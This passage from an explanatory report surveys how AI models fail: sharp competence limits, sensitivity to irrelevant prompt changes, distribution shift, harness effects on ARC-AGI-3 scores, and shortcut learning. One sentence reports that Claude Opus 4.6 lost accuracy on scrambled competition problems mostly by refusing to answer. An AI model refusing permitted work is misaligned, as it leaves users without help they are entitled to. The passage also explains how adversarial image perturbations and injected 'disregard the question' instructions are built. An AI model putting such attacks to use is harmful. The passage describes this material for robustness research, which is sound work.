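A model might always succeed on tasks below a certain length and always fail on longer ones, with a limit of ten minutes for one kind of task, two hours for a second, a day for a third and twelve days for a fourth. On a test with equal numbers of each kind at every length, its average accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and finally zero as tasks passed each limit. A smooth curve through those points would suggest graceful degradation with difficulty, even though accuracy on each kind of task drops from 100% to zero at a single length.

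Measuring difficulty by human time is especially likely to mix tasks in this way. Peng and colleagues point out that two tasks that take a person equally long may differ in how many stages they have, how much each stage depends on the last, and how easily the model can check its work. For example, a hundred independent renamings in a program and one awkward change to its database might each take an afternoon.

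Time horizons have grown quickly. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on a revised set of tasks, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. These results show that models can complete longer tasks, but they don't show that accuracy now falls more gradually as tasks get harder.

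### Comparison with the knowledge cliff

Lenat and Feigenbaum pictured expert systems on a high plateau that ends where their knowledge ends. The accuracy of current models also drops steeply on some tasks. The evidence is better for current models because researchers have measured their accuracy at many sizes of the same problem, which nobody seems to have done for the expert system MYCIN.

Much of the decline, though, happens because a language model can know a rule, apply it correctly a hundred times and then get it wrong. Symbolic AI barely had this problem. An expert system with a correct rule for the Tower of Hanoi would solve 12 discs as reliably as three, because a conventional program doesn't make more slips when it applies a rule more often. Its performance fell when a case needed a rule it lacked, as with cholera. Better step accuracy, written reasoning or a tool that runs code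 can help a language model complete longer tasks without any new knowledge of the subject.

The hard moves in Checkers Jumping are more like MYCIN's missing rules. o4-mini consistently gets particular positions wrong, so asking again doesn't help. But MYCIN's builders could read its rules to see which cases they covered, while Pushkin and Abbé had to test every step to find o4-mini's hard moves.

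## Sensitivity to changes that should not matter

A language model can fail on a problem well within its abilities because of a detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as the punctuation between a label and the text after it. Image classifiers show a more extreme version of this weakness, since changing every pixel by an amount too small to see can make them report a different object. How bad the problem looks depends on how researchers measure it and on whether their changes are really irrelevant.

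### Average drop, worst case and flips

Take a set of questions and a set T of changes that leave every right answer the same, such as ten rewordings. Let f(x) be the system's answer to question x, and let c(x) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are three common ways to measure sensitivity:

- The *average drop* is the mean of c(x) − c(t(x)) over all questions x and all changes t in T.
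- The *worst-case drop* is the mean of c(x) − min c(t(x)), where the minimum covers the original question and every changed version of it.
- The *flip rate* is the share of pairs of x and t for which f(t(x)) differs from f(x).

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Each of ten rewordings turns four wrong answers right and four right answers wrong, and no two rewordings turn the same right answer wrong. The average drop is zero because the gains and losses cancel. The flip rate is at least 8%, and more if some wrong answers change to other wrong answers. The model answers only 40 questions correctly in every wording, so the worst-case drop is 40 points.

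The average drop matters most to someone who asks many different questions once each. The worst case matters when somebody can choose the wording, for instance to get a loan application past an automated check. Adding changes to T cannot make the worst case smaller, so worst-case figures are comparable only if they use the same set of changes. A developer can calculate the flip rate without knowing the right answers, an advantage that *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) points out for a similar measure.

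A program that gives the same answer to every question scores zero on all three measures, so they mean little without the system's accuracy.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually imperceptibly, to make a system give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy and colleagues, drew attention to adversarial images and raised the question of how a network that classifies new images well can fail on images that look identical to them. The paper's tentative answer was that adversarial images are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet there is one close to virtually every test image. Test accuracy is an average, so it can be high even if the worst case is very bad.

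Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the image, w the weights and η the alteration, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose that no input value may change by more than ε. The score rises most if every value with a positive weight goes up by ε and every value with a negative weight goes down by ε. With n input values, the increase is

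ε × n × (average size of a weight)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights average 0.01 in size and each value changes by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, the score rises by about 5.9. In a classifier that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, that is enough to raise confidence in an answer from 5% to 95%.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, as noise usually does in a large network, and would typically move the score by only about 0.015. Their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the effect of a designed change grows in proportion to that number.

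Researchers had generally accepted this explanation by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). However, the explanation assumes that a deep network is close to linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces. The networks also bent more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear argument still shows how many tiny changes can add up, but it at best approximates what happens in a deep network.

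It also doesn't explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that many of these patterns are predictive features of the images. On this view, training a network only to predict labels doesn't discourage it from using a faint texture that reliably accompanies cats, even if people don't notice the texture. The alteration seems irrelevant to people, but it changes features that the network has learned to use. This proposal is compatible with the earlier explanation, which concerns how the effects of the weights add up rather than where the weights come from.

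If Ilyas and colleagues are right, making a network ignore these patterns should lower its accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark, addresses this loss. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it reduced errors on ordinary images of handwritten digits, so the loss may depend on the task.

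Adversarial training has reduced the problem without eliminating it. Researchers now commonly test defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and let each pixel value change by up to 4/255. A good score is therefore evidence of robustness to small pixel changes, but not necessarily to rotation or fog. It also does not mean that the network categorizes images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion after examining many of the highest-ranked robust classifiers.

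### Prompt formats and rigid scoring

A prompt has many arbitrary features. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitalisation of labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing and the numbering of options, while leaving the other words unchanged. They then measured the spread, which is a model's accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst.

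With only ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a search over 320 formats. Using larger models or adding more worked examples to the prompt did not remove the effect. The choice of format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points, switching to another format made it lose by at least two points 14% of the time.

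Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often count the option label (such as A, B, C or D) to which a model gives the highest probability as its answer, instead of reading what it writes. If a prompt leads the model to begin with a sentence instead of a letter, that label may not match the answer it would have written. Scripts that search a response for an exact string can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

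Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 prompt templates per test and had another language model judge whether each response matched the right answer. On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points when scored from label probabilities and half a point when scored by the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics test whose scoring script already recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were very stable with either method.

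Sclar and colleagues mainly scored answers by label probabilities, so this objection applies to their largest figures. But Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade the answers to 50 questions from each test, and for 27% of the questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. The figure was 14% for the science questions, where Gemma 2's average accuracy had barely moved. With better scoring, a model's average is stable, but some of its individual answers still depend on the template.

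### School mathematics

The best-known test of irrelevant changes is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics questions, into templates with replaceable names and numbers, generated 50 variants of each and tested 25 models. According to Apple's summary, every model did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but played no part in the solution cut performance by up to 65%. Such a clause might mention that some of the apples in a counting problem are smaller than the others. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

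Unlike changing a name, changing a number changes the right answer. The method should stay the same, but the arithmetic may become harder. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the numbers in the variants were larger on the whole than those in the original questions. They retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. In four of those, the change was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers.

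This weakens the claim that all the models declined, but it doesn't show that the other 12 were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

A clause may be relevant to a question even if its writer thought it was not. If a shopping problem mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, a reader may reasonably think the discount should be used. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which repeated the test on frontier models of 2026, reports that the effect shrank drastically when it excluded questions in which the added clause could affect the calculation. Much of the original drop may therefore come from questions that did not meet the test's requirement that the added clause be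 irrelevant.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used the same 100 original questions and checked that each alteration left the answer unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent, weighted towards the larger alterations.

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
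| Paraphrases | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Changed formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The scores of the two stronger models, both from 2025, barely changed under the first four kinds of alteration. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, by 21 points. All four models did worse when the prompt also contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard the question. Such an order arguably changes the right response, so the last row is weaker evidence of this failure. Language models wrote and checked most of the alterations, which may have introduced errors.

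Irrelevant details did more harm in two studies of Bangla questions. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 20% of its accuracy on school mathematics when the questions contained two irrelevant details. The same model lost no accuracy when Golsefid's English questions contained irrelevant sentences. *DAGGER* (2026) found drops of 14 to 20 points in reasoning models. The difference may be due to the language or to the details themselves, which were closely related to the problems and perhaps harder to ignore.

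In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), adding distracting material lowered accuracy on a test of social bias from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1. For most models, material that resembled the question again did the most harm. Such material may contain what looks like evidence for a wrong answer, so these drops partly reflect misplaced trust in a source.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from a difficult American school competition, for example by reversing the letters of every word. In most cases the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model refused to answer. Decoding is an extra task, so these figures overstate sensitivity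 to irrelevant changes, which makes the small losses of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more impressive.

### Individual answers behind a stable average

The strongest models' average scores now drop only slightly on most of these tests, but their individual answers can still change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of meaningless made-up words before exam questions, so nothing in the added text could be mistaken for a clue. They estimated the success rate on each question from 20 attempts without the strings and 20 with them.

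The table gives results for up to 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Instability is the average size of the change in a question's success rate, whether up or down. The last column gives the average drop among the tenth of questions whose success rates fell most. Both measures exclude the estimated variation that repeated attempts would produce anyway. All figures are in percentage points.

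| | Average change | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro would pass any test based on average accuracy, but its success rate fell by about 16 points on the worst-affected questions. These models answered with written reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much less unstable, and asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points. But more reasoning did not always help further, and the success rate on some questions still fell sharply at the highest setting.

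A more accurate model does not always give more stable answers. Training Google's base Gemma 4 12B to be an assistant raised its accuracy on an older exam from 58.5% to 78.5%, but the drop in the worst tenth also grew, from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

It is hard to predict which questions a model will get wrong. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between models in how each question's success rate changed. Success rates tended to change somewhat more on questions where a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether they would rise or fall. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the same adversarial image often fools networks with different designs and training data. That would make sense if the networks had learned the same faint features, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed. Random strings probably just change answers that were already close to changing,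 and those answers differ between models.

### Rule programs and rewording

Most irrelevant changes could not affect an expert system. MYCIN, for example, received only short answers to its own questions, so the layout of a patient's notes never reached its rules. Similarly, renaming the symbols in a logic program does not change its results, as long as the programmer renames them consistently. *INDUCTION* (2026) tested language models with this kind of renaming on 30 logic problems. GPT-5.2's score rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, and Gemini 3's fell from 40.0% to 33.3%. Each change is a net difference of two problems, which could easily be chance.

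MYCIN's small vocabulary gave it this stability by keeping out irrelevant facts, but it also left out relevant ones, such as the cholera patient's loss of fluids. A language model can take account of almost anything a user mentions, which helps with cases nobody planned for but also lets irrelevant details influence the answer.

Symbolic programs lost this protection when they had to accept ordinary English. A program that matches its input against fixed phrases may accept "move the chair to the garden" but not "put the chair outside". Almost any rewording makes it fail, so it is far more sensitive to wording than a current language model, which usually handles both sentences correctly. However, the program can report that it found no match, and the user can try another phrase. When a rewording changes a language model's answer, the new answer may be just as fluent as the old one.

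Sensitivity to wording is therefore not new, but it is now much rarer and harder to notice. Adversarial images have no close precedent in expert systems. An image classifier combines 150,528 values, each of which may mean almost nothing alone. In MYCIN, weak evidence could also add up to near certainty if too many rules applied at once, but the system avoided this largely because a physician had already summarized the patient's case as a short list of facts.

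## Failure when the data distribution changes

When a hospital replaces its scanners, every image that its diagnostic software receives changes at once. The data a model receives also changes when a company sells the model in a new country or keeps using it for several years. How much accuracy the model loses depends on what has changed, and so does the remedy. Developers can correct for some changes with a single new statistic, while others require new examples.

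### Three kinds of shift

A training distribution gives a probability P(x, y) to each combination of an input x, such as a scan, and a right answer y, such as a diagnosis. It can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is, given the input. The second version swaps x and y. Statisticians classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

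In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. For example, developers might train a skin-cancer classifier mostly on photographs of light skin, and a clinic might then use it on patients who mostly have dark skin. Any given photograph has the same correct diagnosis in the training data and at the clinic. Accuracy falls only if the classifier learned a poor rule for photographs that were rare in training.

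In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose that a test gives the right result for 90% of people who have a disease and 90% of people who don't. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of positive results are correct. In a screening programme where 1% of people have it, only about 8% are. The test's overall accuracy is 90% in both places, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the change. But the correction is easy, because it needs only the new frequency of the disease:

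P_new(y|x) ∝ P_old(y|x) × P_new(y) / P_old(y)

For a positive result, this gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018 for disease and 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198 for no disease. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives an 8% probability of disease.

In *concept shift*, P(y|x) changes. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the systolic blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130. A model trained on older records is now wrong about every patient with a reading of 135, even if the patients have not changed. Nobody could detect the change from the readings alone, so the developer needs newly labelled cases. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

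Real shifts usually combine these. A second hospital may have different scanners, sicker patients and doctors who label borderline cases differently.

### A limit on the new error

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on how badly a learned rule can do after a shift. Let H be the set of rules that a learner can choose from, such as every possible cut-off for blood pressure. The source S is the distribution it learned from, and the target T is the new one. For any rule h in H, the error rates ε satisfy

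ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_S(h) is the *source error*, the rule's error rate on the old distribution.
- ½ d(S, T) is the *distance between the distributions*. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. This term is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of rules. It involves no right answers, so developers can estimate it from unlabelled data.
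- λ is the *error of the best shared rule*, the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no available rule suits both distributions.

The proof compares h with the best shared rule, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. h and h* disagree on the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

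In the hypertension example, the patients are the same, so the distance is zero. Suppose 10% of them have readings between 130 and 140. A cut-off anywhere in that range will misclassify some of them under the old definition and the rest under the new one, so λ is 10%. A model that was perfect under the old definition can therefore be wrong at most 10% of the time under the new one, and here it is wrong exactly 10% of the time.

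The bound is rarely so informative. A neural network can represent such varied rules that two of them may agree on almost all source inputs and disagree on almost all target inputs, which puts the limit close to 100%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) also points out that bounds based on distance only restrict how far accuracy can move and don't predict where it will end up.

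*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that even an arbitrarily small shift can invalidate a claim that a system is general if it makes tasks from a "cliff set", on which the system fails, more common. The effect depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1% of the tasks can lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, though that may be enough to put a system below a pass mark. Slightly changing every task could lower accuracy much more, but only if the system has a sharp competence boundary or is sensitive to small changes.

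### Measured drops

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same instructions for checking labels. Every model was less accurate on the new test set. Most lost between 11 and 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%.

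Recht and colleagues considered three explanations. Chance was not enough, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. Researchers might also have tuned their models to the original test set over the years. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained slightly more:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

The remaining explanation was a difference between the two distributions. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so the new set was probably just a little harder. A small difference in how people selected the photographs lowered accuracy by as much as about five years of research had raised it. But the drop reflects both difficulty and unfamiliarity, so it isn't a pure measure of poor transfer.

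WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, collects shifts that occur when people actually use models, such as new hospitals, new cameras and later years. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, models consistently had substantially lower accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues asked whether one could predict these drops. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks, on datasets that included three from WILDS, and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on data like its training data. Accuracies can't pass 100%, so they first stretched both axes with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Most of the points then lay close to a straight line:

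Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

The table gives R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | The worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after training on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
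| Wildlife photographs only | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues called this pattern "accuracy on the line". When they varied a model's size, the length of its training or the number of training examples from the same distribution, the model moved along the line. For these shifts, then, the best model to choose for new conditions is the one that does best under the old ones. The line is usually below the diagonal, however, so even a well-chosen model tends to lose accuracy.

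The WILDS dataset Camelyon17 is an exception to the usual pattern, in which accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data. Models trained to find tumours in breast-cancer tissue are tested on samples from a new hospital, which stains and photographs its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new one, so their original scores would not help the new hospital choose between them.

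The relation can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that a combination of noisy data and irrelevant features can make models with higher accuracy on old data do worse on new data. Presumably a model that fits mislabelled examples has to use features that mean nothing, and those features change when the source does. (The next section deals with features that predict the answer in only one place.)

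### Effective robustness and CLIP

If accuracy on new data rises predictably with accuracy on the original data, a model's drop in accuracy is a poor measure of any special robustness. *Effective robustness* is the difference between a model's accuracy on new data and the accuracy predicted from its score on the original data. The formula from Recht and colleagues predicts that a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet will score about 64% on ImageNet-V2. If it scores 70%, its effective robustness is about six percentage points.

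CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed very robust to changes in the data distribution. OpenAI trained it to match images from the web with their captions, which allowed it to classify ImageNet's photographs without having trained on ImageNet. It did about as well as a standard ImageNet classifier on the original photographs and much better on variants such as sketches.

The comparison favours CLIP, though. Sketches are outside the training distribution of a classifier trained almost entirely on photographs, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which has many sketches. CLIP might have scored far above the line because its training data already included images like those in the test.

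Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation in two studies, published in 2024 and 2025. In the first, they removed the images most similar to the test images from a large web dataset, until the rest resembled the tests no more closely than ImageNet's training images do. CLIP models trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but still did well overall, so close matches to the test images were not the main reason for the gain. In the second study, they separated photographs from drawings and other renditions. Models trained only on photographs lost much of CLIP's advantage on renditions. This suggests that CLIP needed to train on other sketches to do well on a new one, though not on near-copies of it. A good part of its apparent robustness came from a wider training distribution, and much less from an ability to generalize beyond it.

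### When the training data is most of the web

The same doubt applies to any language model trained on much of the web, especially as developers rarely publish the training text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges that out-of-distribution data is hard to define for such models and starts with a small, controlled case. It adds typos to the input of a model trained from scratch on short stories that GPT-4 generated. Those stories should contain essentially no typos, so typos are out-of-distribution for that model, though they are ordinary input for a commercial chatbot.

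For a large model, "out-of-distribution" can mean at least four things:

- *Unseen text* is a sequence of words that did not occur in training. Almost any prompt of a few sentences qualifies, so doing well on unseen text shows little more than that the model hasn't memorised the answer.
- An *unseen combination* puts familiar parts together in a new way, such as a competition problem with the letters of every word reversed.
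- An *unseen task* needs a rule or skill that no training example demonstrates, such as how to play a game with new rules.
- *Later events* happened after the training cut-off, the date at which the collection of training text ended.

Events after a model's training cut-off are attractive for testing because the date is easy to check, but they can still resemble the training data in most respects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's cut-off. However, the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the original for years. Other later events cause concept shift, where the right answer to the same question changes. When a new prime minister takes office, for example, a model needs up-to-date facts more than an ability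 to generalise to answer "Who is the prime minister?" correctly.

Recent models can still lose a lot of accuracy on data that researchers class as out-of-distribution. *OODBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 93% on ordinary images, 58% on one out-of-distribution set and 42% on a harder one. Gemini scored 88%, 52% and 35%. Guessing would give about 50%. Unfamiliarity alone should move accuracy towards that level, so scores well below it suggest that something in the harder images leads models to the wrong answer.

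### ARC-AGI-3

Unseen tasks are the most demanding of the four, and it is hardest to guarantee that they really are unseen. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes a series of tests meant to consist of such tasks. In the first two, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation kept its official test puzzles secret. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third test, explains how developers could get around this secrecy by generating huge numbers of similar puzzles and training on the solutions. It reports that Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours while solving a puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC, so this kind of puzzle was not new to the model, even if that particular puzzle was.

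The third test consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The 25 public games are only a demonstration. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 unpublished "semi-private" games, which are harder and deliberately use mostly different mechanics.

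The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a strong human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

Taking twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so a player who finishes only the first of five levels can get at most 6.7% for the game. An average near zero means a model finished few levels or wasted many actions. A score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, and the foundation included a game if at least two of ten people solved it completely.

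When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and actions back to the game. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI objected that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of a long history. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra both with the standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that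 uses OpenAI's own context management:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

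The games were equally unfamiliar under both harnesses, so most of what Astra lost with the standard one must have come from poor access to its own earlier work, not from an inability to cope with new games. A low score on an unfamiliar task is weak evidence of poor transfer unless the tester has ruled out such causes. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported in July that Claude models could score 99% on the public games if a harness made them write each game's rules as a program and test it. ARC Prize has not verified that result, and a harness designer can study the public games in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

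Astra's score is good evidence that a language model can work out unpublished rules from a few observations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models work well only in domains that their training covers well enough. A strong version of that claim is now hard to defend, unless Astra's training included many similar games.

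Keeping the benchmark's games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on thousands of artificial games in the same format. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this risk and says that the official leaderboard will try to discount such training. An outsider who sees only a score still can't tell whether it came from practice on similar games or from a general ability to learn.

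ARC-AGI-3 also can't measure a drop in performance, because it has no set of familiar games to compare the new ones with. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but people also find the semi-private games harder, so the gap could reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity, as with ImageNet-V2.

Finally, the test measures adaptation, which Ben-David and colleagues' bound leaves out. The bound applies to a fixed decision rule, whereas Astra wrote down the rules of each game as it discovered them and changed its plans accordingly. A tumour detector at a new hospital usually can't adapt in this way, because nobody tells it which of its answers were wrong. ARC Prize adds that the games have deterministic rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

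### The scope of an expert system

An expert system has no training distribution for new cases to depart from. MYCIN's rules, for example, did not depend on a sample in which some infections were common and others rare. If a rule is right for every case within its scope, covariate shift within that scope is harmless because it only changes how often each case occurs. If a rule is only usually right, like the boat rule that ignored leaks, covariate shift can make it fail more often by making the exceptions more common.

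Concept shift affects hand-written rules and trained networks equally. If the systolic threshold for diagnosing hypertension changes, a rule that still uses the old cutoff of 140 mmHg misclassifies the same patients as a network trained on the old records. The rule is easier to repair, because an engineer can change one number, while the network's developers have to relabel records and retrain it.

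An expert system may fail as badly as a neural network on cases outside its scope. But anyone who knew what MYCIN was for could see that cholera was outside its scope. Someone using a model trained on most of the web has no comparable description of the model's scope to check a case against.

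## Shortcut learning as a cause of failure

An image classifier that has seen cows mostly in pastures may learn to recognise grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. The grass is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people use the system. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem. Their examples included poor transfer to new datasets and, at least in part, adversarial images.

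### How training favours a cue

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

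Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. The stars are in the same places in these test examples, so a model that uses location passes as easily as one that uses shape. A model that counts white pixels would also pass, because the moons were smaller than the stars. To tell these rules apart, a tester needs pictures in which location, size and shape are no longer correlated.

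Suppose a cue agrees with the right label in 95% of training cases, while the feature developers intended the model to use agrees with it in 90%. The table shows the accuracy of a model that uses only the cue and of one that uses only the intended feature.

| | Data from the same source | Cue unrelated to the label | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Intended feature only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

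A developer who compares test scores will choose the model that relies on the cue. That model's accuracy generally equals the share of cases in which the cue matches the label, so it declines steadily as the cue becomes less reliable. A shortcut alone therefore doesn't produce a sharp competence boundary.

Using both features would not raise the test score. If their errors are independent, the two features disagree in 14% of training cases, and the cue is right in 68% of those. The most accurate rule for the training data is therefore to always follow the cue. A network that learns this rule has interpreted its data correctly. To learn a different rule, it would need other data or some assumption about which features matter.

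### Why simple cues win

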